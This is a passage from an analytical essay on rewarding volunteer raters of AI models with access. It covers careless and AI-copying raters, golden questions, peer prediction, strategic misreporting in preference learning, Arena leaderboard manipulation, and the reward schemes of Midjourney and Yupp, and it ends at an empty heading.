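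How much harm careless votes do depends on what the votes are for. Small differences can decide the order of a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the votes that most affected Arena's rankings. In one dataset, removing two votes out of more than 57,000 changed which model came first, according to MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*. On a platform with expert raters and carefully written prompts, changing the top model required removing 83 votes out of 2,575. Careless votes do less harm to a reward model, since random labels narrow the gap between two scores without changing which answer is ahead.

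Careless raters' errors cancel out only if they choose at random. If they all pick the longer or prettier answer, their errors add up. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in the matter, disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes and blamed voters' taste for bold text and emojis. But random votes would also have produced disagreement about half the time, so this figure alone isn't enough to tell whether voters share a bias or just aren't paying attention.

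### Checking a rater when there is no right answer

Having an expert label some of the same pairs and checking whether the rater agrees is a poor test of care when the labels are preferences, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *How Humans Help LLMs*. In their model, a rater labels a fraction η (eta) of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. Each careful label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, so even a perfectly careful rater will often disagree with the expert.

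If 60% of people prefer answer A and the expert is also 60% likely to choose it, a careful rater and the expert agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who flips a coin. If the split is 90 to 10, they agree 82% of the time. The number of labels the expert has to inspect to tell a careful rater from a guessing one grows very quickly as the split gets closer to even.

Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of inspections needed to reliably distinguish a fully careful rater from one who was careful only 80% or 90% of the time. The minimum was between 100 and 500 labels per rater on three of four real datasets, even for an inspector who knew exactly how the population would split on every pair. It was much smaller on the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner. If a rater gives 1,000 labels a week, an expert might have to redo several hundred of them, so the developer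 could ask the expert to do the rating instead.

The proposed alternative is a self-consistency check, in which the rater gets some pairs twice. Someone flipping a coin repeats their first answer half the time. If careful raters do so 95% of the time, that rate holds however unusual their preferences and however close the pair. The check needs no expert and requires only one extra label per repeated pair. In the calculations, it beat the best possible expert check over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when most pairs were close.

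The weakness of showing raters the same pair of answers twice is that it assumes careless raters choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent but may not have read either one. Swapping the answers' positions the second time would catch raters who always pick the one on the left, but not those who go by length.

Golden questions can catch raters who simply pick the longer answer, if the developer includes some pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing questions that have certain answers and look like all the others, and using a few tens of them, or up to a hundred. That is a small share of the work for a contractor who gives 1,000 labels, but for a volunteer who gives twenty a week, even ten golden questions would be half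 a week's work. A volunteer scheme would therefore have to add up the results over many weeks.

They tested the second rule on 90 paid raters from Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Some raters got golden questions that looked ordinary, and others got golden questions containing an instruction, such as to select the first option. In both groups, raters who answered every check correctly were more accurate on the rest of the work than raters who missed one. The difference was larger with the ordinary-looking questions. This is evidence that well-disguised questions identify careful raters better, but it doesn't establish that the reward made anyone more careful, because it only compares raters who passed with raters who failed.

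Both papers also study how the reward should depend on the result, and their findings are a problem for tiers. A tier with a pass mark works like an all-or-nothing bonus. As the number of checks grows, a rater can be more confident that a given level of care will be enough to pass, so they relax until they are only just above the mark. A reward that rises steadily with the score avoids this. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, the developer's loss from being unable to observe care directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n with a rising reward, where n is the number of checks, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the loss to a quarter with a rising reward and to about 44% with a bonus. A developer could keep two tiers based on how much people rate, and adjust the access within each tier according to the quality of their ratings.

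### If an AI answers the checks

All of this assumes that a careless rater does worse on the checks than a careful one. A rater who pastes each pair into a chatbot and copies its choice may do no worse. If the chatbot passes as often as a careful person, then g equals a, the left side of the condition is zero, and no reward is large enough to make raters answer carefully.

Golden questions are particularly vulnerable to raters who copy an AI's answers, because they need certain answers, and pairs with certain answers are easy for an AI. The golden-question paper uses a reward model to choose them. On most of the paper's datasets, that model agreed with the human labels more than 90% of the time on the 10% of pairs it was most certain about. A rater who copied an AI that gets 90% right would pass the ten-question test 99% of the time, compared with 88% for the careful person. A more valuable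 tier would then make copying more attractive, since copying is more likely to earn it than answering carefully.

Self-consistency checks don't catch raters who copy answers from a chatbot, because a chatbot can easily give the same answer twice. Minimum reading times don't catch them either, because a script can wait before submitting. The developer could choose golden questions that AI systems get wrong and people get right, but such questions are hard to find, and each new model makes some of them useless. Copied labels also defeat the purpose of the scheme, because the developer could get them far more cheaply by asking the AI directly.

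### Scoring raters against each other

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when nobody knows the right ones. It scores each person by how their answers relate to other people's. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for comparisons.

Take three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. The first rater's payment depends on all three labels:

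| The other two labels | Payment for choosing A | Payment for choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| C beats B, and A beats C | +2 | −2 |
| B beats C, and C beats A | −2 | +2 |
| C beats both or loses to both | 0 | 0 |

A rater who prefers answer A to answer B has some reason to think A is good and B is bad. They should therefore expect other people to place a third answer, C, below A and above B more often than the reverse, so choosing A is the better bet. Suppose all orders of the three answers are equally likely and each rater identifies the better of two answers 80% of the time. An honest label then earns 0.24 on average, a random one earns nothing, and a deliberately reversed one loses 0.24.

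The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answers if everyone else is honest. Among equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy, none pays raters more than honesty, although reversing every label pays the same. The proof assumes that raters have broadly similar tastes and care only about their payments, and it leaves out the effort of forming an opinion.

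Chen, Feng and Yu tried the method on a survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. When they used people's real rankings, more than 75% of the raters had a positive average payment, compared with about half when every label was random. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose 249 women of similar age and background who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking. Even in this group, nearly a quarter of the people whose rankings were apparently sincere would have had a zero or negative average payment.

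Copying from a chatbot is a problem here too, because the theory assumes that each rater forms a separate impression, and raters who copy the same AI share one. If every rater in the example above copied the same AI, each label would earn 0.67 on average, almost three times as much as an honest label.

### Could access replace the payments?

Unlike a payment, access can't be negative. The developer could add 2 to every score, so that scores run from 0 to 4 and each point earns some access. An honest rater would then get 2.24 points per label and a random clicker 2, so raters would get nearly all their access just for taking part.

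A second difficulty is that most peer prediction methods reward honesty only on average. That is enough when each extra point is worth the same to the rater, as with small amounts of money, but it may not be enough when points count only above a pass mark, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. One established method gives more points for agreeing on a rare answer than on a common one. Suppose raters mark 20% of answers as harmful, and two raters who agree on "harmful" get 5 points each, while two who agree on "harmless" get 1.25. If a second rater confirms 60% of honest "harmful" labels, an honest rater averages 1.5 points per answer, and a rater who always chooses "harmful" averages 1. But if unlocking the better model takes 5 points on a single answer, the honest rater has a 12% chance of unlocking it and the rater who always chooses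 "harmful" has a 20% chance.

The developer can fix this with a lottery, in which each score sets the rater's chance of winning one fixed prize, such as a month in the full tier. The rater then cares only about the chance of winning, which is highest for honest answers. With the comparison payments, a score of −2 would give no chance of winning, 0 an even chance and +2 a certain win. Honest raters would win 56% of the time and random clickers 50%. With these rates, the effort condition becomes 0.06·B ≥ 0.9, so the prize would have to be worth at least 15 times the effort of careful work.

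Zhang and colleagues improve on this by splitting the questions into groups, holding a separate lottery for each and adding up the results. Answering honestly is then still a rater's best strategy under any rule that gives more for a higher total, including a pass mark. If a rater gave 400 labels, each with its own lottery and peers, and needed 212 wins, an honest rater would pass about 90% of the time and one who clicked at random about 12%. Careful work would be worthwhile if the rater valued the tier at only 1.17 times the effort involved. But at 57 seconds a label, the faster of the speeds mentioned earlier, 400 labels take more than six hours.

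*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler method, in which two raters judge the same items and each earns points for every pair they put in the same order. Rewarding agreement often encourages people to give the popular answer. For example, if nearly everyone marks submissions as acceptable, a rater who finds a bad one does better by calling it acceptable too. Comparisons are less vulnerable to this because neither answer is the popular choice before anyone has read the items. The paper proves that if a rater's honest comparisons are always more likely than not to match a peer's, honesty is best under any reward that rises with the score, even if raters differ in skill.

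Tiers can therefore replace money under this rule, and they require far fewer labels. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, while a random clicker agrees with anyone on 50%. With 45 labels and a pass mark of 27 agreements, honest raters pass about 90% of the time and random clickers about 12%, similar to the rates with 400 lotteries. However, two people have to label every pair, so the developer gets half as many different pairs for the same work.

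### Do agreement checks punish honest minority tastes?

Checking raters by their agreement with others can penalize expertise, and the mathematicians from the earlier example are an extreme case. They choose the correct but untidy proof over the polished, flawed one 95% of the time, against 27% for other raters, so an honest mathematician agrees with an ordinary rater on only 29% of these pairs. If a fifth of the 45 labels are pairs like these, the mathematician's chance of passing falls from about 90% to 58%. Deliberately choosing the flawed proofs would raise it to 93%, so the check would reward the best-informed raters for hiding what they know.

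The theory doesn't rule this out. *Carrot and Stick* warns that its method may fail when tastes are polarised, for example among phone buyers, where some want the newest features and others want reliability and a low price. The 2026 rule allows for raters who are less accurate than others, but not for raters who lean the opposite way.

Tastes can also differ without forming clear groups. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge the reasoning, writing style and other qualities of answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and as much time as they wanted. Their agreement never rose above 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that removed raters for disagreeing would have removed people who were trying hard.

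Some platforms use such filters anyway. *am-ELO* (2025) estimates an ability score for each Arena voter and treats a negative score as anomalous. A voter with a negative score tends to prefer models that others rank lower, which could reflect carelessness or an honest difference in taste. *3D Arena* (2025), which ranks AI systems that generate three-dimensional objects, flags users only if the probability of their disagreeing with the consensus that much by chance is below 1 in 100,000. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. A test this strict avoids flagging most people with unusual tastes, but it also misses most careless people. If ordinary voters match the consensus 68% of the time, someone clicking at random would typically have to vote more than a hundred times before being flagged.

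Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing raters' overall rankings of the models instead of their individual votes, because people who disagree about particular answers often agree about which models are better. This requires many votes from each person. The developer could also compare mathematicians only with other mathematicians, who would agree on 90% of the proofs, but it would first have to identify them. It would also need at least two of them to judge each pair, which is difficult when the group is already short of raters.

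Basing access on golden questions and self-consistency is safer than basing it on agreement with other raters. Agreement is better used only to decide whose answers to look at more closely. Golden questions are fair to minorities if they test facts or careful reading rather than taste. A mathematician could help choose the ones about proofs, because a reward model trained on everyone's labels would score a polished but flawed proof well above a correct one. Neither golden questions nor self-consistency would catch a rater who reads carefully but lies on the ordinary pairs to steer the model.

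## Can raters who want to steer the model be kept honest?

A rater who wants chatbots to stop hedging might mark down every cautious answer, including the ones they privately think are right.

Offering more access doesn't discourage false labels, because they take as much effort as honest ones and earn the same access. Tiers may even attract people who want to steer the model, since they also value the influence they gain by rating. Suppose that, for one casual user in the three-type example, the value of the chance to steer exactly offsets the effort of rating. That user would gain 0.03 from the full tier and 0.02 from the partial one, so they would join the full tier instead of staying out, and would supply three and a half times as many labels as a moderate user.

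### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose three raters say how formal a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their true views are 2, 4 and 9. If the developer uses the mean, honest reports give 5. But if the third rater reports 10, the mean rises to 5.33, closer to what that rater wants. On a scale with no upper limit, the third rater could report 21 and get exactly 9.

The others can do the same. If the first rater reports 0 and the third reports 10, the second can bring the mean to exactly 4 by reporting 2. All three reports are then false, and no rater can do better by changing only their own.

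Using the median, or middle report, removes the temptation. With honest reports it is 4. If the third rater reports 10, it is still 4, and a report below 4 would only move it further from the 9 they want. The same holds in reverse for the first rater, and the second already has what they want. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. It would still be 4 if the third rater's true view were 4.5, or if the third rater needed a formal chatbot for work and the other two hardly cared.

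### Do comparisons prevent exaggeration?

Raters usually choose between two answers instead of giving a number, but this still leaves room for exaggeration because pooling their choices works much like a Borda count. In that voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that with enough labels, and with every pair compared equally often, a standard reward model puts answers in the same order as a Borda count. Training matches each answer's predicted number of wins to its actual number, so an answer that wins more comparisons gets a higher score, whichever answers it beat.

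Voting theorists have long known that a Borda count rewards strategic voting. Suppose five raters each compare three answers, A, B and C, in pairs. Three raters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, but all five think C is the worst. With honest labels, A wins eight comparisons, B wins seven and C wins none. Now suppose the two who prefer B falsely label C as better than A, a pair that doesn't include B. A's wins fall to six, B still has seven, and the reward model scores B highest.

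A label also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give that information a lower score, which spares most users a little reading but may prevent a few from going to college. A low-income student can't put extra weight on the label that matters most to them. Their only way to add weight may be to lie about other pairs, so not everyone who misreports is acting in bad faith.

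One defence is to change how the developer combines the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate than a Borda count, such as those that always choose the answer that beats every other head to head, if there is one. In the example with five raters, such a rule picks A even after the two raters lie, because A still beats both B and C by three labels to two. The rule doesn't help the low-income students, who are outvoted on the one comparison they care about.

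According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), ordinary training can also be safe from manipulation under certain conditions. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, and the trained model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Each rater then adds one percentage point to the chance of the answer they choose, so they have no reason to choose the one they like less. In effect, the model picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that rater would choose. This requires that raters always choose consistently, that the training questions match the ones users later ask, and that the model reproduces the split in opinion. Developers usually train the model to favour whichever answer scores higher instead.

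Choosing a rater at random can be very bad for the group. If nearly everyone slightly prefers one answer and a few people desperately need the other, those few will rarely get it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much worse the result can be than the best outcome. But they found only limited losses when they applied the rule to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, where such lopsided conflicts were uncommon.

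### What honesty costs the group

Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever other people do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training can meet this standard without payments. In the paper's setting, k raters each label n pairs of answers that the developer has chosen. A rater's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of its features, and only the rater knows the weights. Raters can label honestly or as if they had different weights. The developer wants the model that gives raters the highest average satisfaction.

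In one of the paper's examples, one rater cares only about one feature, say accuracy, and a second rater cares only about another, say warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for warmth. If both raters are honest, the developer chooses A, because it gives them 1 in total and B gives them 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses B. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

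Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that preventing such lies can greatly lower raters' average satisfaction. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible average, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

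To see where the tenth comes from, suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer that is worthless to the other nine, and all ten like the same second choice almost as much. The second choice is worth nearly ten times as much to the group as any one favourite, but a rule that follows a single rater will never pick it, even if that rater is chosen at random, because every rater would pick their own favourite.

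The result is less discouraging if the developer can adjust each feature of the model's answers without affecting the others, as if each had its own dial. The paper proposes an algorithm for this case:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own labels.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate, which is wider for raters who gave fewer labels.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
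4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

With separate dials, the developer turns a feature up if its median weight is positive and down if it is negative. A rater who likes warmth can't turn it up further by claiming to love it, for the same reason that the third rater gained nothing by reporting 10. The first rater in the two-answer example no longer has a reason to lie either, because the model can now be accurate without being cold.

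The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of labels. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to

κ·√(d/n),

where d is the number of features and κ (kappa) is larger when the rater's pairs cover less of what the model could do. Four times as many labels per rater would halve this limit. The group's loss compared with the best possible model is at most proportional to

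√(d/k) + κ*·k·√(d/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the labels cover the best model's behaviour. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each has to give four times as many labels to keep the second term the same, or eight times as many in total. That is a lot to ask of volunteers who give twenty labels a week.

The first term also relies on the median weight being close to the average when there are many raters. The paper derives this for any group without too many extreme views, but it isn't true when views are lopsided. Suppose two-thirds of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and the rest give it +8. The average is +2 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The algorithm would turn the feature down, although the group as a whole would benefit from more of it. This is the same problem as with the Pell Grant.

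Treating the features of a written answer as separate dials is also a strong assumption. More detail usually makes an answer longer, and a warning that makes one reader safer makes another feel patronised. When features are bundled, a rater can again gain by pretending to dislike something other people want.

### Charging raters for their influence

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose using charges to discourage lying. They consider groups that share one model, such as departments of a company, each of which reports its preferences and its size. If the developer maximises total satisfaction and charges nothing, a group can nearly always gain by exaggerating.

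Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which people pay for the harm their participation does to everyone else. In the example with accuracy and warmth, the second rater would choose A and get 0.5 if the first rater were absent. If the first rater takes part honestly, the developer still chooses A, so the first rater does no harm and pays nothing. If the first rater lies, the developer chooses B, the second rater gets nothing, and the first rater pays 0.5. Lying therefore leaves the first rater with 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.5 for being honest.

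Sun and colleagues tested the idea on models based on Llama-2 7B, an open-weight language model. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without charges, a group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its preferences, but adding charges made honesty the best choice in every case they tried. To avoid training a new model for each report, they chose among ready-made blends of two models.

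This doesn't carry over well to unpaid volunteers. The charges are never negative, so volunteers would have to pay the developer to rate its model. The developer could take away access instead, but a casual user in the full tier has only 0.03 worth of access to lose, which wouldn't be enough if their lies did 0.5 worth of harm. Calculating each charge exactly also takes an extra training run to see how the model would turn out without that group, so four departments would need four extra runs and 1,000 volunteers would need 1,000. Sun and colleagues suggest two cheaper approximations, but one weakens the guarantee of honesty and the other may require the developer to pay the group.

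Influence is another possible reward. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who give feedback repeatedly, and calls a scheme truthful if they gain more influence or payment over time by being honest than by misreporting. Raters who want to steer the model are seeking influence, so it could motivate them better than access. But the developer needs a way to find out who was honest. That may be possible for questions of fact, but nothing that happens later will reveal whether a rater truly preferred the warmer answer.

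### How easily can votes move a ranking?

Companies have a financial reason to cheat in Arena's rankings, since a high place brings publicity and customers. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes, so its rankings also share the weaknesses of a Borda count. Three studies estimate how much damage manipulation could do, using past votes instead of interfering with the live site.

| Study | Data | Size of the effect |
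|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) | Simulated copy of Arena | Roughly 1,000 votes could change the ranking |
| *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) | About 1.7 million votes on 129 models | Hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank |
| Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking* | Just over 100,000 votes on 55 models | Single methods moved a model up by as many as 15 to 20 places, and a combination by as many as 45 |

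The first two studies involved few votes, since even 1,000 would be only about 0.06% of 1.7 million. The third allowed manipulation equal to about a tenth of the data, although moving a model up two or three places often took less than 2%. The researchers estimate that the manipulation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of genuine votes. Arena's main text ranking had more than 5 million votes, so it should be harder to manipulate than their dataset, but still possible for a company with a lot to gain.

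Arena's developers worked on the first study. Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. In a note in the paper, Arena said in January 2025 that it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the ranking, but much less money depended on its results then. Arena counts only votes cast before people see the models' names, but it still invites visitors to vote as many times as they like. The second study tested several defences and found that stronger ones were needed.

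Fleisig and colleagues also tried changing the voting rule. Kiribati has used a Borda count in some elections, while Nauru uses a variant that gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. Researchers have documented strategic behaviour in both countries, but it seems much less effective in Nauru. Applying a similar weighting to Arena's data reduced the largest gain from one kind of manipulation from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

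A few hundred false labels would hardly affect a reward model trained on half a million. They are more dangerous where there are few raters. In a language with only one regular contributor, as Zulu had in the Aya project, most of the labels come from that person. Unlike an open voting site, tiered access ties every label to an account with a history, so the developer can limit how much any one account counts on a given topic. This would also limit the influence of honest specialists.

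### Steering with honest labels

Even if every label is honest, someone can steer the model by deciding who rates what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tends to judge health answers unsafe, and Bob, who tends to judge political answers unsafe. Giving Alice the health answer and Bob the political one makes two "unsafe" labels more likely than the reverse assignment would, although each does the same amount of work and tells the truth.

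They tested this on recorded judgements of chatbot safety by 104 people, with each person judging three answers. Using people's past judgements to decide who judged which answers raised the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe by 63 percentage points in one division of the data, but only 5 in another. In a second dataset, of road hazards in videos, they could push the model's average rating up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100. The effect is real, but its size varies too much to predict.

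Volunteers could produce the same effect if they chose which pairs to rate. Someone who wants more warnings could pick only the topics on which they honestly favour warnings and skip the rest. The developer should therefore assign at least some pairs by a rule that doesn't depend on what people are likely to think of them. In the video task, assigning part of the work this way narrowed the gap between the models steered up and those steered down.

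### Would a personal model keep raters honest?

If a rater's labels train only that rater's own model, lying makes the model worse for the person who lied. The trade-off Kleine Buening and colleagues found between keeping raters honest and training the best model for the group also disappears, because with one rater the best model for the group is the best model for that rater. Midjourney's personalisation feature, which adapts images to a user's own choices, gives people this kind of reason to answer truthfully.

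Wojtowicz and colleagues explain more generally why this works. They show that a strategyproof rule is equivalent to giving each rater their favourite item from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. Since raters can't change their own menu, their best strategy is to report what they actually like. With a fully personal model, each rater can choose from the whole menu, and one rater's choice doesn't limit anyone else's.

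A partly personal model doesn't have this property. Suppose the three raters with views of 2, 4 and 9 each get a chatbot whose formality is halfway between the group's mean and their own report. If everyone is honest, the third rater's chatbot is at 7, halfway between 5 and 9. If the third rater reports 10, the mean rises to 5.33 and their chatbot moves to 7.67, closer to the 9 they want. Some exaggeration helps a rater as long as the shared mean has any effect on the personal result. Most affordable forms of personalisation probably have this problem, since they make small adjustments to a shared model. Fully separate models would avoid it, but Sun and colleagues note that they often cost too much.

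Personalisation also encourages honesty only on labels that affect the rater's own use. Someone who wants help with recipes has a reason to rate recipes honestly, but gains nothing personally from judging proofs or descriptions of violence, because those labels matter mainly to other users.

The developer could train the shared model on the same labels that shape each rater's personal model. Raters who care only about their own model would then label honestly, which would also benefit the shared model. But a personal model gives raters no reason to be honest if they mainly want to change what other people see. They could accept a worse personal model, or keep one account for honest personal use and another for steering the shared model.

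## What happened when platforms traded access for ratings?

Before Midjourney gave its raters personal models, it rewarded them with free computing time. Raters chose the better of two images, and the subscribers who rated the most pairs each day earned an extra hour of fast image generation.

### A daily contest for computing time

According to Midjourney's *Earn Free Hours*, the top 2,000 raters each day get one extra hour, which expires after 30 days. Midjourney tells people to pick whichever image they like more, so no choice is wrong, and the rules don't mention any check on how carefully people choose.

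At some point Midjourney stopped the reward, blaming automation and abuse in *Halting free-gpu rewards*. It guessed that a large group, "perhaps as much as 50%", was rating only for the free hours, but didn't say whether it meant half the raters or half the ratings. The ratings help choose the images on its front page and improve its algorithms, and Midjourney said the abuse was starting to hurt its systems. It asked people to keep rating for fun, to be helpful, or "to see what happens".

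Midjourney later brought back the same reward for the same 2,000 places. According to its announcement, *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours*, Midjourney had new systems for detecting bots and abuse, and it threatened to ban people who used bots or kept "mashing random buttons". Both changes came before personalisation, which each announcement describes as still on its way. Midjourney's help page, *Complete Tasks*, still offered the hour in June 2026.

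Midjourney never published how the number or quality of ratings changed while the reward was off. The company later brought the reward back, which suggests that it received fewer ratings from goodwill alone than it wanted. It then kept the reward in place, perhaps because the new checks had reduced abuse to a level it could accept. But Midjourney may have had other reasons for both decisions.

### Why a contest on volume rewards speed

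In Midjourney's contest, unlike in a fixed tier, the amount of rating required depends on what everyone else does that day.

Suppose 2,000 people each spend half an hour a day rating pairs of images. At five seconds a pair, each person gives 360 careful ratings, and they all earn the free hour. Then 500 newcomers discover they can press a key every half second without looking, which gives each of them 3,600 ratings in half an hour. The newcomers all earn the free hour, and 500 of the careful raters get nothing for the same work as before. To earn it again, those raters have to rate for longer or look less closely.

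If Midjourney instead gave an hour to anyone who rated 360 pairs, the newcomers would still get an hour they didn't deserve. But they could stop after three minutes, and no careful rater would lose out. The data would also be much better:

| | Contest | Fixed requirement of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful ratings | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Random ratings | 1,800,000 | 180,000 |
| Random share of all ratings | 71% | 20% |
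| How a true preference of 73% appears | 57% | 68% |

In both cases a fifth of the raters are careless. It matters whether Midjourney's 50% referred to raters or ratings, because if half the raters were abusing the contest, they could have supplied far more than half the ratings.

When a contest rewards the number of ratings without checking their quality, careless raters are more likely to win than careful ones. The effort condition therefore can't be met, and a more valuable prize only makes carelessness more tempting. The contest also gives nothing to someone who would happily rate 100 pairs a day, whereas a partial tier would reward them.

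The contest limits what Midjourney gives away to 2,000 hours of computing time a day. Midjourney also doesn't need to know in advance how much rating people will do to earn an hour, because competition among the raters determines that. A company that sets a fixed requirement has to guess. If it requires too many ratings, few people will take part, and if it requires too few, it gives away computing time for very little.

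The competition may not be fierce in practice. The pseudonymous writer gwern rated 5,445 pairs in a week while trying out personalisation, or nearly 780 a day, and found it easy to reach the daily top group. By then Midjourney was using attention checks, and gwern had passed dozens of them. Even fifty checks would have been less than 1% of the ratings. Checks take up a smaller share of the work here than they would for a chatbot volunteer who gives twenty labels a week, because an image pair takes seconds and people rate hundreds of them. But gwern still found the checks insulting after the first six or twelve.

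In the same account, gwern had to make an effort after many ratings to stay careful and not pick the glossy, unoriginal image, and thought this would be easier if people had to do fewer. Many of the pairs were also uninformative. If Midjourney can already predict a choice with 95% confidence, the rating yields less than 0.29 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice it can't predict at all. A contest based on the number of ratings counts both equally. This is one person's experience, but the arithmetic holds for any rater, so Midjourney could probably ask for far fewer ratings by choosing the pairs better.

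### When the reward is a personal model, or nothing

Personalisation gives people a reason to rate honestly, but perhaps not for long. It worked for gwern, who could see the difference in the images, but an estimated 93% of the week's ratings, those after about the first 400, added very little. Another user replied that they had rated around 2,000 images and that the result captured some of their tastes remarkably well, even though most of those images were "crap". Neither account is evidence that people would keep rating once their personal model works.

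Midjourney has appealed to goodwill when seeking ratings for new versions of its image generator. *V7 Rating Party!* asks people to choose the more beautiful of two images, or to skip the pair if they aren't sure. It calls the ratings "very serious" and warns that the images are deliberately plain, boring or bad, because the new model has to learn from junk too. *V8 Rating Party!* repeats the request almost word for word. Neither mentions free hours or any other reward. Midjourney's help page lists this kind of rating as a separate task, but doesn't rule out that these ratings count towards the daily contest.

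Midjourney would probably not have repeated the approach for version 8 if the version 7 round had failed. A second version 8 round, described in Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, lasted one day and covered only prompts for images containing text. People may be willing to do dull work for a day when they are looking forward to the result. That makes goodwill a reasonable way to collect a burst of fresh labels just before a release, when old labels are least useful. The daily contest instead provides the new ratings that the front page needs all the time.

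Midjourney also runs surveys about personality and taste, and guarantees extra hours to everyone who completes one. This reward comes closest to the theory's fixed tiers, because people know what they have to do and can't lose the reward to someone who works faster. Someone could still answer at random, but repeating a survey would earn nothing more if Midjourney counts it only once per person.

### Yupp's credits

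Yupp, which opened to the public in June 2025, let people compare answers from more than 500 AI models. Users entered a prompt, read two answers side by side and chose the better one. They could also explain their choice. In return they got a digital scratch card, usually worth 0 to 250 credits. According to Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, 1,000 credits were worth a dollar, and users could withdraw up to $10 a day and $50 a month once they had 5,000 credits.

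Yupp users also needed credits to chat. Make Tech Easier, a technology site, found that a new private chat cost about 100 credits and a follow-up question about 50. Anyone who stopped rating would eventually run out of credits, which addresses the problem of people who use a model but leave when asked to rate it. A public chat, which other users could see, cost half as much as a private one, a difference worth about 5 cents.

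If the average scratch card was worth 125 credits, the middle of the usual range, a user would gain 25 credits from a private chat and 75 from a public one. Reaching the withdrawal minimum would take 200 private chats or 67 public ones. For most people, the main benefit was probably free use of models that normally require a subscription. The Tom's Guide reviewer did much better, making $6 in about half an hour, but that would take at least 24 cards even at the top of the usual range. The same review puts typical earnings at $1 to $5 an hour.

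Every rating could earn a little more access, so this was a sliding scale rather than a set of tiers. It suited people who already had questions to ask, because reading the answers was part of getting help. It worked less well for collecting labels on questions nobody would ask for their own benefit. The reviewer thought that programming, logic puzzles and image generation earned more, so the rewards may have encouraged some people to ask such questions anyway.

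Yupp rewarded the reviewer more for ticking more feedback options, which a careless rater could also do. The amounts were also so random that two equally useful ratings could earn very different sums, so users would have struggled to tell whether careful work paid better. Yupp attracted reward hunters immediately. *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025), written in crypto slang by an anonymous author, appeared on 14 June. It told readers to avoid "mindless repetition" and give rich, consistent feedback, so at least some reward hunters believed that Yupp could distinguish careful feedback from careless feedback.

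The monthly limit kept Yupp from spending too much on any one person, but it also gave people a reason to open more accounts. Make Tech Easier suggested signing up with a secondary Google account, though for privacy rather than profit. In *Investing in Yupp*, the company's lead investor, a16z crypto, emphasised that Yupp digitally signed each set of preferences and asserted that nobody could manipulate the rewards or results. A signature can show which account gave a label and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the person read the answers.

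### Why did Yupp close?

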